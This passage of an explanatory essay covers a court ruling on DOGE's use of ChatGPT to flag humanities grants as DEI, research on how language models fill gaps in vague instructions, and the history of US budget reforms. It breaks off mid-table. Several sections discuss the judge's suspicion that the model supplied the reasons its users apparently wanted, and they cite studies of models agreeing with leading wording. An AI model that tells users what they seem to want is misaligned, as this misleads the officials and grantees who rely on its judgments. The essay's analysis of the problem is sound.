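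The usual figure for flagged grants is 1,057. McMahon wrote that DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI "in this manner" and terminated them for that reason alone, but for the number she cited the list of terminated grants, not the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers. A wire story carried by TribLive reports that the DOGE team flagged 1,057 grants in its first spreadsheet. If the model answered "Yes" for all of them, it flagged 91 percent of the descriptions it received. But the 1,057 may include grants that Fox marked based on the staff ratings, so the 91 percent is only a rough estimate.

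A "No" did little to protect a grant. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It called 1,057 of the listed grants DEI and cancelled the other 420 or so without that label. A grant without the label therefore still had about a nine in ten chance of being cancelled. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were also after grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration." A perfect classifier would have changed the reasons on the spreadsheet, but most of the grants would probably have ended anyway.

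### What the answers looked like

"How the City Became Plastic" is a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programs between 1950 and 1980. The model answered "Yes." Its explanation accurately summarized the project, including the industry's influence on city officials to favor plastics, but ended with the tag "#DEI" without connecting the project to DEI. Historians who disagree about other cases would presumably agree that this answer is wrong under either Fox's definition or McDonald's.

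Another grant was for digitizing flap books, which have paper flaps that readers lift, from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. The aim was to keep the books interactive on screen. The model's rationale was that the project would address a gap in digitization practices, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts." The gap was technical, and the model seems to have added the idea of inclusivity. McDonald testified that the rationale "mischaracterizes the grant."

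In other cases, the model relied on a word from the application itself. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton as "visitor-responsive, inclusive, inquiry-based," and the model treated "inclusive" as alignment with DEI principles. Grant applications often use such words, and a single one is enough to meet a test of whether a project relates to DEI "at all."

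A project to digitize African-American newspapers from mid-century California is a harder case. The model flagged it for "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices," which describes the work fairly. Fox's definition of DEI would include it. McDonald didn't think it was DEI, and the judge noted that it fits comfortably within what Congress told the NEH to support. A better model couldn't have settled this, because the disagreement is over what "DEI" means.

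The model gave different answers for two similar grants. A discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan, got a "Yes" because it would recognize those veterans' contributions. A program in which veterans, active military and West Texas residents would read war literature got a "No," with the explanation that it "focuses on veterans." Both projects were for and about veterans, but they differed in ethnicity, which is what Fox said he was looking for, so the model was arguably applying his definition consistently to this pair. McMahon saw that consistency as the problem because it meant that race had decided the answers.

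The model was less consistent elsewhere. It flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany for celebrating Dutch colonial culture, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra for "sharing valuable cultural heritage." Reasons like these seem to apply to almost any humanities project.

The people who drew up the final lists did no better. They kept a project on the records of a Jewish federation but cancelled a Holocaust education program at a Catholic university. McDonald couldn't explain why they had kept the federation project.

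### Did ChatGPT supply the reasons its users wanted?

McMahon suggested an explanation for the stranger rationales. It would "hardly be surprising," she wrote, if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to meet that demand. Language models do sometimes give users the answers they seem to want, but nobody had tested whether that happened here, and the ruling didn't depend on her explanation.

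The evidence is mixed on whether the model answered "Yes" because it inferred that Fox wanted that answer. The prompt's wording doesn't reveal that he hoped for a "Yes," and the model sometimes answered "No." If Fox sent each description in a new conversation, the model couldn't have inferred his preference from repeated requests. If he sent them all in one conversation, it could see its earlier answers and may have kept answering the same way. A simpler explanation is that Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to a broad, undefined idea, and the model found a relation because one can nearly always be found.

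Rerunning the descriptions, ideally on the same version of the model, would help to tell these explanations apart. One run could replace "DEI" with a subject the user would not seem to be hunting for, such as agriculture. If the model still produced strained connections, such as that museums preserve the heritage of farming regions, the low bar would be the more likely cause. Another run could ask whether each project is unrelated to DEI. A model that judged the grants consistently would reverse its answers, while one that tended to agree with the user might say "Yes" to both questions. A third could compare fresh conversations with a single long one. The most direct test of the judge's idea would be to tell the model that the user hoped to keep the grants. If the judge is right, the number of "Yes" answers should then fall sharply.

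### What the court decided

McMahon held the terminations unlawful on several separate grounds.

DOGE had no authority to terminate the grants, because Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and the termination letters carried his name. But DOGE staff had written the letters, added his signature and sent them. On April 1, McDonald had written to Fox that where a rationale made clear a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding." He added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT wrote the rationales he was objecting to.

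The judge also ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from penalizing private speech for its viewpoint. The government had argued that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech, citing Supreme Court cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which let the government keep abortion counseling out of a family-planning program it funded. The judge distinguished those cases because Congress had set the limits in them, whereas here Congress had told the NEH to support many of the subjects DOGE treated as disqualifying. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, but held that it may not take back existing ones because it dislikes their ideas. She also held that targeting grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was a further violation.

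Finally, she held that DOGE had denied grantees equal protection of the law by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants. The government denied classifying anyone that way and said it was rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and reducing waste. She replied that race, ethnicity, religion and sex "do not measure waste." A study of the civil rights movement is not wasteful just because it concerns Black people. The government had relied on the DEI label, and nobody had compared the cancelled projects with others on merit or shown that they cost more than they were worth.

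The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint-based classification. According to its brief, Fox had used the model only to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale," and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step." It is reasonable to say that an official who reads a machine's suggestion and then decides independently has made his own decision, but this doesn't help the government much. Fox was acting for the government, and he either made the classifications himself or adopted the model's.

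McMahon found that Fox had adopted the model's classifications. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and copied the rationales word for word into its spreadsheets. Neither Fox nor the government could point to one grant where he had disagreed with a "Yes" and kept the funding. She held that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

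That rule depends on officials having adopted the model's output, and the facts here were extreme. The ruling doesn't settle how much checking an official would have to do before a model's error stopped being the government's decision. As a district court ruling, it also doesn't bind other courts.

### What depended on the tool

Most of the ruling would stand if nobody had used AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application. Cancelling grants because they were awarded under Biden did not require a classifier. The keyword list had already sorted projects by race and sexual orientation before anyone used ChatGPT. On viewpoint, the judge wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct," because the label led to the cancellation.

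A precise definition of DEI, listing the activities the term covers, would have made the answers more consistent but wouldn't have made the review lawful. When grants pay for private speech and the definition picks out a viewpoint, a more accurate model would only carry out the violation more reliably. An operator therefore has to check that a criterion is lawful before working to clarify it.

The tool did affect how the case was proved. Fox had done nothing to keep the model from relying on race, and in hundreds of rationales the model gave a protected trait as the reason for its "Yes," as in "This project focuses on the history and experiences of a Black community." McMahon took these to show that the trait alone had produced the classification. That conclusion is a little hasty about the model, because a stated reason may not be what produced the answer, but it is sounder about the government,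 since Fox put those reasons in his spreadsheets and defended several of them under oath.

### The grants after the ruling

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants on the same or similar grounds. The order covers a certified class of grantees as well as the named plaintiffs. It does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Claims for money owed under a grant generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, so some grantees may need to file a second lawsuit there to collect.

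The ruling also looks most open to challenge on that division between courts. The government had argued that the whole dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court had sided at least partly with that argument in two emergency orders in other grant cases in 2025. McMahon reasoned that those orders didn't reach claims based on the Constitution, which that court has no power to hear in a case like this one.

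ACLS separately appealed the judge's earlier dismissal of other claims in August 2025, taking the case to the federal appeals court in New York, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Those claims concern closed NEH offices and programs, and the court scheduled argument for May 29, 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), whose headline should name the National Endowment for the Humanities.

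In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over DEI-related grants to University of California researchers, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The dispute appears to be *Thakur v. Trump*, the case from which McMahon took her account of DEI as a viewpoint. The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but doesn't endorse it. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the government has appealed the May ruling on the NEH grants, or how many grantees have received their money.

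## How a language model fills in what its instructions omit

Fox never told ChatGPT what DEI meant, but it still answered his question 1,162 times. A model's default is what it does when its instructions don't settle a point. Defaults come from the text the model learned from, the training its developer added afterwards, hints elsewhere in the prompt, and any worked examples the operator supplies.

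A model learns most of what a word means in pretraining, when a developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions that each gave a word a new meaning. When they deleted the new meaning, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, used the word's usual meaning about 98 percent of the time. That is sensible, but the usual meaning of "nonessential" probably comes in good part from news stories about government shutdowns, where it describes work that can stop for a few weeks.

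Developers then train the model further with sample answers and ratings of its output to make it more useful. This training adds habits that no operator asked for, such as opening with a summary.

The prompt also contains cues that its writer may not have noticed. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), the language of a question affects which country's rules a model assumes. The VA prompt had stronger cues, since Lavingia called the contracts to be cut "munchable" and in places told the model to be aggressive.

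Worked examples can outweigh a written definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort reports of political violence in Pakistan, using written definitions and 20 similar labeled reports. When they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" on the examples but left the definitions alone, the score of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.81 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. When they swapped the definitions but not the examples, it scored 0.39 against the new definitions. When they swapped both, it scored 0.79. If an operator writes a new criterion but illustrates it with last year's decisions, the model may therefore apply the old criterion.

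### Sixty unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues, whose definition of underspecification appears earlier, also measured how well models fill gaps in instructions. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, advising travelers, and writing product descriptions. They took some from prompts already in use and found others by asking a model what might go wrong or by looking at errors in models' answers. They kept only the requirements that at least one of three human annotators thought important.

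Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. Scripts or a second model checked the answers against all 20. In a sample, the second model's checks matched human judgment about 96 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as guessed if more than 98 percent of a model's answers met it. By that standard, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 guessed the unstated requirement in 41.1 percent of cases.

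The models did best on format requirements, guessing 70.7 percent of them. They did worst on conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveler about bad weather, and guessed only 22.9 percent of these. A spending criterion consists largely of conditional requirements. For example, a rule to keep maintenance contracts for equipment that carries a patient's weight might matter for a few dozen contracts out of ten thousand, and a model is unlikely to guess it.

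Developers seem to be poor judges of which instructions they can leave out. Models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to, so many of those instructions were redundant.

The models' guesses were also unstable. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. When a developer updated its model, performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. For instance, answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim than answers from the May version. An agency that reruns the same prompt after an update could get a different list of contracts.

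Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o almost stopped using analogies. This effect may partly explain why the VA model overlooked the exception for billing audits, which was in a long prompt with many other lists.

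Yang and colleagues had more success with software that searched for the requirements worth stating and dropped the rest. It raised the average score by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. They still recommend testing the requirements that the prompt leaves out, because the next version of the model may not meet them.

None of the 60 requirements called for a judgment of value. For example, a script or a careful reader can check whether a reply mentions visas, and most developers of travel advisers would want it to. But when "waste" means "not worth the cost," the two officials who disagree about the county bus want opposite answers, so the model has no shared expectation to guess. An operator therefore can't use the 41 percent figure to estimate how often a model will judge waste as the operator would. The instability seems more likely to extend to judgments of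 waste, because a prompt that omits the standard leaves the model free to apply different ones, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### When a definition competes with a familiar label

Supplying a definition helps only if the model uses it. Political scientists worried about this early because they often sort texts with a codebook, a written set of definitions, rules and examples for each category. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith warned that a model given a full codebook might still rely on the meaning of a concept it learned in pretraining. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this because the two definitions usually lead to the same answer.

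Researchers separate the effect of a label from the effect of its definition by swapping definitions. They might attach the definition of a rally to the label "march" and see whether the model follows the label's usual meaning or the new definition. Mishra and colleagues did this without giving the model worked examples. On news reports of protests, Llama 3.3 followed the label's original meaning 57 percent of the time and the supplied definition 24.5 percent. On sentences from party platforms, which had 49 possible labels, the figures were 49.5 percent and zero.

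Training two smaller models on thousands of human-labeled texts improved their ordinary accuracy. It also made them stick more closely to the original meanings in every comparison, but it did not reliably make them better at following the definitions supplied. So if an agency trained a model on its past cancellations, accurate predictions of those cancellations would be poor evidence that the model could apply a new criterion.

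A spending criterion usually narrows or stretches a word's meaning, which is a smaller change than defining a march as a rally, and a model may miss it altogether. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested both slightly wrong and badly wrong definitions. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct definition required the second sentence to be necessarily true, while a slightly wrong one required it only to be possibly true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and 0.83 with the slightly wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. It apparently already had a fixed interpretation of the task. Definitions made more difference on specialized tasks such as sorting posts about mental health, where GPT-4's score rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

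Fuller definitions help on average. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, used a scheme for political events in which announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging it counts as a protest, and ending it counts as yielding. Four small open models averaged 0.457 with only the names of the 15 categories and 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But reversing the order of the entries, with their wording unchanged, altered 21.2 percent of the answers on a subset of the texts.

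Training can make a model much better at following definitions that contradict their labels. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a model with ordinary instruction training kept only 21 percent of its performance when given such definitions. A version trained to use the definitions in its prompt kept 68 percent, and one trained directly on swapped labels kept all of its performance.

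The strongest current models have nearly solved the simple version of the problem. On Wu and Xiao's 1,244 questions, GPT-6 Astra followed the stated new meaning 99.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0 percent. The choice of model therefore still matters, and an agency with tens of thousands of contracts to process has a reason to pick a cheap one.

Commercial contracts were harder than those questions, which each contained one clear redefinition. Wu and Xiao tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, first without and then with the contract's own definition of the relevant term. The definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 percent. With them, the model corrected 163 wrong answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions depended on other parts of the contract, such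 as a redacted exhibit. Some questions were also faulty, so these figures may slightly understate how well the model did.

### How the question is worded

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US insurance case, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping." Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and described doing so in his opinion. He reasoned that models can provide useful evidence of how people use words because they learn from so much everyday writing. An official who asks a model whether a contract is "nonessential" relies on much the same idea.

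Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Prompting from the bench*. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance scenarios, wording the question nine ways without changing the facts or the policy. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or added a "not." Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

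That result is less bad than it sounds, because most of the 15 models were small and one wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which people also find hard to follow. GPT-4, the strongest of the models, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But it gave the same verdict on all nine in only five scenarios, so someone who wanted a particular answer could often have found a wording that produced it.

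Consistency alone wouldn't have been enough. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the models gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With the best possible cutoff, its answers would have predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always predicting "covered." In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor. Her policy covered sudden flows of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of the people asked thought she was covered.

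The "do you agree" wordings come closest to leading questions in this experiment. When the statement put to Llama 3.3 changed from "John is covered by the insurance" to "John is not covered by the insurance," its rate of "covered" verdicts fell by 46 points, so it tended to accept the negative statement. This lends a little support to Judge McMahon's suspicion that ChatGPT gave DOGE the reasons it wanted. But agreeing with a sentence in the prompt differs from working out what the user hopes to hear, and Purushothama and colleagues didn't give the models a user with a stake in the answer.

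*Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews this line of work, concludes that the most advanced commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give an implausible answer when asked for a yes or no. It suggests that judges have a model produce arguments on both sides and then assess them critically. The NEH prompt instead asked for the verdict first.

### Whose reading fills the gap

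Sometimes a word has several legitimate readings and the model picks one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this "ambiguity collapse." In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts." In 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its catalog to avoid reviewing each book by hand.

They accept that people and institutions routinely settle ambiguous words, and that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. Their objection is mostly about authority. When a judge or an agency fixes the meaning of a contested word, people can ask for the reasons and appeal the decision. A model's reading usually comes without either safeguard, and it applies to everything the model processes. If fifty contracting officers reviewed ten thousand contracts, each with their own idea of waste, similar contracts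 would be treated differently, which is unfair, but no single idea would decide every case. With one model, a single reading could decide nearly all of them, even though no official had chosen it.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers but varied much less than people's. On a question about immigrant detention, the models' answers were higher than people's in about 94 percent of pairings. An operator could easily mistake a model's steady, moderate answer for a human consensus.

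Kruse (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In that study, GPT-4o played 2,835 survey respondents with realistic demographic profiles, and each was asked what counts as a "vehicle." The spread of answers didn't differ detectably from that of the real survey. The original survey dates from 2020, so GPT-4o may have learned from text about it, a concern Kruse addresses. The two findings are compatible if a model can reproduce a range of opinion when told to speak for different people but gives a narrow range of answers when asked without that instruction, which is how officials nearly always ask.

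The interpretation also depends on which company made the model. AI companies publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and sent them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini prioritized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency. The pattern was more mixed on social equity and justice.

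Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to be hard, so the models would disagree much less on everyday ones. Their second test is closer to a spending review. They gave three models OpenAI's full specification, which is far longer and more careful than an instruction like "flag nonessential contracts," and asked each to judge whether particular answers complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from reading the same principles differently.

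In the cases where five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five violated their specification 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Many of the problem cases came from principles that were contradictory or ambiguous. So when models disagree about a contract, it is worth rereading the criterion before blaming a model.

These differences may reflect a political lean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research showing that models disproportionately reflect the opinions of particular demographic and ideological groups. They also cite reporting that xAI's Grok 4 gave answers that tracked Elon Musk's posts. An earlier study, described in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that GPT-4 systematically favored certain interpretations of constitutions in complex cases. This evidence shows that models aren't neutral on contested terms, but none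 of it measures how they judge public spending. Any lean could well differ between companies and even between versions of one model. If an administration left "waste" undefined, neither it nor its opponents could count on the model's answers to fit their politics.

### Asking and assuming

A human analyst told to "flag the nonessential contracts" would probably respond with questions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied how models respond to incomplete requests. They took the full instructions for tasks such as writing a short program or solving a word problem and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the models could ask questions at any point.

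Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score fell from about 90 percent when the models had the full instructions at the start to about 65 percent when they did not. The models often assumed the missing details, gave a finished answer too early, and then kept that answer when later information contradicted it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the drop may be smaller for current ones.

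In a spending review, the model seldom gets a later turn. The NEH and VA prompts required answers in a fixed format, which left no room for the model to ask for a definition.

Older models occasionally declined to answer. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did so when the definitions for the sentence task were flatly contradictory, but none of the smaller models did. GPT-4 didn't object to the slightly wrong definitions, which are closer to the mistakes an operator would make.

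Newer models are not always better at knowing when to hold back. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), models judged 100 claims about what would have happened if something had been different, labeling each "valid," "invalid" or "conditional." GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92 percent of the time. It correctly rejected only 20 percent of the invalid claims, compared with 75 percent for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. A spending review that marked nine out of ten contracts "it depends" would be honest in a way, but it wouldn't save much work.

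Models offered a neutral label don't always use it properly either. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 58 scenarios against 10 contracts. They could answer that a contract covered the scenario, denied coverage, or didn't apply. Claude got 88 percent right, ChatGPT 73 percent and Gemini 65 percent. The most common error was to answer "denied" when the contract had no clause on the subject. The VA model did much the same with the ceiling lifts.

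### What stronger models can and can't guess

The best argument for leaving things out of instructions comes from contract law. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent of the time. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and the rest from the particular contract's wording.

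The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60 percent, which was still better than any group of people managed. An operator with a conventional idea of waste, such as paying for software licenses that nobody uses, can therefore expect a good model to fill many gaps correctly if it has the facts. The risk of a wrong guess is greatest when an operator means something unusual by a common word.

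Wu and Xiao found the same weakness in the strongest model they tested. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked about the terms without supplying the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 4.2 percent of questions wrong when a word had its usual meaning, 12.7 percent when the word was invented, and 36.5 percent when it was a common word with a special meaning. An older DeepSeek model made more errors in all three cases, but their order was the same. An invented word seems to mislead a model less than a familiar word with a special meaning. By that logic, Lavingia's "munchable" was a safer label than "nonessential," because it had no established meaning in contracting that could conflict with his instructions.

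Models in this experiment also gave little sign that anything was missing. When Wu and Xiao asked the DeepSeek model the same questions ten more times, it repeated 41 percent of its original errors identically every time. On the redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Comparing its answers with a second model's would have been little help, since DeepSeek also got wrong 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

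Having DeepSeek write its own definition first barely improved its accuracy, which was 70 percent with no definition, 71 percent with one it had written from general knowledge, and 97 percent with the real one. Its own definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong. Models drafted most of these questions and their answer keys, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between 71 and 97 percent is too large for a few bad questions to explain. An official who asks a model to define "waste" and then apply the definition will get a more explicit version of the model's default, which is somewhat useful because the official can read the definition and reject it.

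Wu and Xiao could mark answers right or wrong because each word had a definition, which they withheld. The NEH review had no single definition of "DEI" to check answers against, because Fox and McDonald meant different things by the term.

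## Stating what spending is for: budget reforms from the 1940s to now

Governments were trying to write down what a program is worth decades before anyone could ask a language model to do it. In 1940 the American political scientist V. O. Key complained that budgeting experts had focused on procedure and neglected the main question, which was on what basis officials should decide "to allocate X dollars to activity A instead of activity B" (quoted in *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform*).

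A rule from economics is to keep moving money from A to B as long as the last dollar does more good in B. This works well when A and B produce the same thing. If the county's bus gets someone to the doctor for $40 and a taxi voucher does it for $55, the bus is the better buy.

Suppose instead that the alternative to the bus is a nurse who makes home visits at $200 each. Then $10,000 buys 250 rides or 50 visits, and the bus is the better use of the money only if a ride is worth more than a fifth of a visit. These prices don't show whether it is. An economist could estimate both values from what people would pay, but richer people would pay more, so the estimate would give their trips extra weight. Whether to correct for that, and by how much, is a judgment about fairness.

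Key thought that neither economic theory nor adding up the power of interest groups could settle his question. Wildavsky (1964), in *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, argued that any general rule for dividing a budget imposes a set of values, which usually go unstated. He saw a budget as the result of politics, where people register their preferences through votes and vetoes. *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform* draws a related conclusion from the historical record, that budgets follow changes in public opinion about the proper role of government.

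A model asked which contracts are wasteful also has to weigh rides against visits. If the operator doesn't specify how many rides are worth one visit, the model uses its default. Officials have made several serious attempts to specify such tradeoffs.

### Planning-programming-budgeting, 1965 to 1971

In 1949 the Hoover Commission, which advised on reorganizing the federal government, proposed that agencies present their budgets by activity instead of by type of purchase. Congress could then see what it cost to run a hospital, rather than just spending on salaries and supplies, but not whether the hospital was the best use of the money.

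Planning-programming-budgeting (PPB) was meant to show that. Robert McNamara introduced it at the Defense Department in 1961, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt it in 1965. Officials had to group their activities by objective, write memoranda explaining the main choices, and project costs and results several years ahead. They also did special studies of hard questions. Agency heads judged this material before the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, did.

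The method suited some military choices. Air Force bombers, land-based missiles and Navy missile submarines were all meant to deter a nuclear attack, but each service had budgeted for its own weapons. Once officials listed them under one objective, they could compare how much deterrence another billion dollars would add if spent on each.

Civilian programs often had more than one objective. Congress set up the school lunch program in 1946 both to protect children's health and to increase demand for American farm products. Suppose a school could feed children equally well on cheaper imported food. An analyst who classified the program under child health would count the extra cost of American food as waste, but one who classified it under farm income would not, because supporting American farmers was the purpose. The choice of category therefore partly determined what counted as waste before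 any analysis began.

Wildavsky attacked PPB in a 1969 article, "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS." He argued that nobody knew how to state the objectives of a whole government and relate all its spending to them, as the system required. Agencies responded with large amounts of paperwork that their leaders couldn't use. Wildavsky supported analysis and wanted to save it by separating it from the annual budget, so that a few good analysts could study questions somebody wanted answered.

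Charles Schultze, Johnson's former budget director, defended the system in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that bargaining would continue to decide budgets, but argued that bargainers do better when they know what each choice costs and achieves. He also argued that someone should speak for efficiency, since everyone else is arguing for a program. This answers the charge that analysis and politics can't mix, but it also concedes Wildavsky's main point, because someone still has to tell the advocate for efficiency what the program is meant to achieve.

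The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. In a 1973 study, the budget scholar Allen Schick put much of the blame on how agencies had run the system. Many had given PPB to new planning staffs while the old budget staffs carried on as before, and Congress kept voting money through its usual accounts. So the people who decided on the money mostly didn't use the written objectives. The Defense Department, where the Secretary did use them, kept a version of PPB for decades.

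### Zero-based budgeting and the ranking of packages

Under zero-based budgeting, officials had to justify a program's whole budget, not only the increase over last year. Peter Pyhrr developed the best-known version at the electronics company Texas Instruments. Jimmy Carter adopted it as governor of Georgia in the early 1970s and brought it to the federal government as President in 1977.

Managers divided each program's budget into "decision packages." The first described the least the program could usefully do and what that would cost. Each further package added more service, up to the current level and sometimes beyond it. Managers ranked their packages, and their superiors merged the rankings into a final list. Packages were then funded in order from the top of the list until the money ran out.

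Imagine a county with three services that cost $460,000 at their current levels, and only $400,000 to spend. Its officials might rank the packages like this:

| Rank | Package | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food inspection, complaints only | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | Clinic, three days a week | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | Bus, two days a week | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | Clinic, two more days | $80,000 | $330,000 |
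| 5 | Food inspection, yearly visits to every kitchen | $60,000 | $390,000 |
| 6 | Bus, three more days | $70,000 | $460,000 |

The county pays for the first five packages, and the bus drops to two days a week. If the officials swap the last two, the bus keeps its five days, the total is exactly $400,000, and inspectors visit only kitchens that someone has complained about. The method narrows the decision to a fairly clear choice between three days of bus service and a yearly inspection. This is more useful than asking whether the bus is "essential," since two days of service may be essential even if five are not. But officials still have to rank those two packages, which is Key's question again, and the method doesn't give them a way to do it.

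Managers can also rank tactically. A manager who suspects that the county would never give up inspections can rank them low and a pet project high, and expect the county to fund both.

Georgia produced too many packages to read closely. Robert Anthony, a Harvard accounting professor, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1977 that there were about 11,000, and that a governor who read them for four hours a day for two months would have about a minute for each. George Minmier, who studied Georgia's system in the mid-1970s, found that it had given managers better information about their programs but had not clearly shifted money between them. Thomas Lauth reported in 1978 that the state's budget officials still worked largely from the previous year's figures.

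The federal version had much the same result. Agencies often set the minimum package at a fixed share of the current budget, so hardly any started from zero. Schick concluded in 1978 that agencies had installed the system quickly because it changed so little about how they made decisions. The Reagan administration ended it in 1981 and then turned to business executives. A later administration rated programs by questionnaire from 2002 to 2008.

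### The Grace Commission's search for waste

In June 1982 Reagan set up the President's Private Sector Survey on Cost Control, better known as the Grace Commission after its chairman, the businessman J. Peter Grace. Its executive committee had 161 members, mostly heads of large companies, and more than 2,000 people reportedly took part. Private donors covered the estimated $75 million cost. In January 1984 the commission presented its final summary of 2,478 recommendations, which it said would save $424.4 billion over three years.

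The commission described its proposals as ways to cut waste, correct failed systems and improve management. Its members had to write down each proposal and a planning estimate of the savings, but not what the affected program was for. Congress then had two of its agencies check the work: the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, and GAO, then called the General Accounting Office.

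The Congressional Budget Office and General Accounting Office's *Analysis of the Grace Commission's Major Proposals for Cost Control* (1984) covered 396 recommendations, which accounted for almost 90 percent of the claimed savings. The two agencies grouped the recommendations into 90 sets and sorted these into management improvements and changes to policies or programs. The figures below are three-year savings in billions of dollars.

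| Type of proposal | Sets | Commission's claim | CBO's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to policies or programs | 35 | 225.0 | 76.4 |
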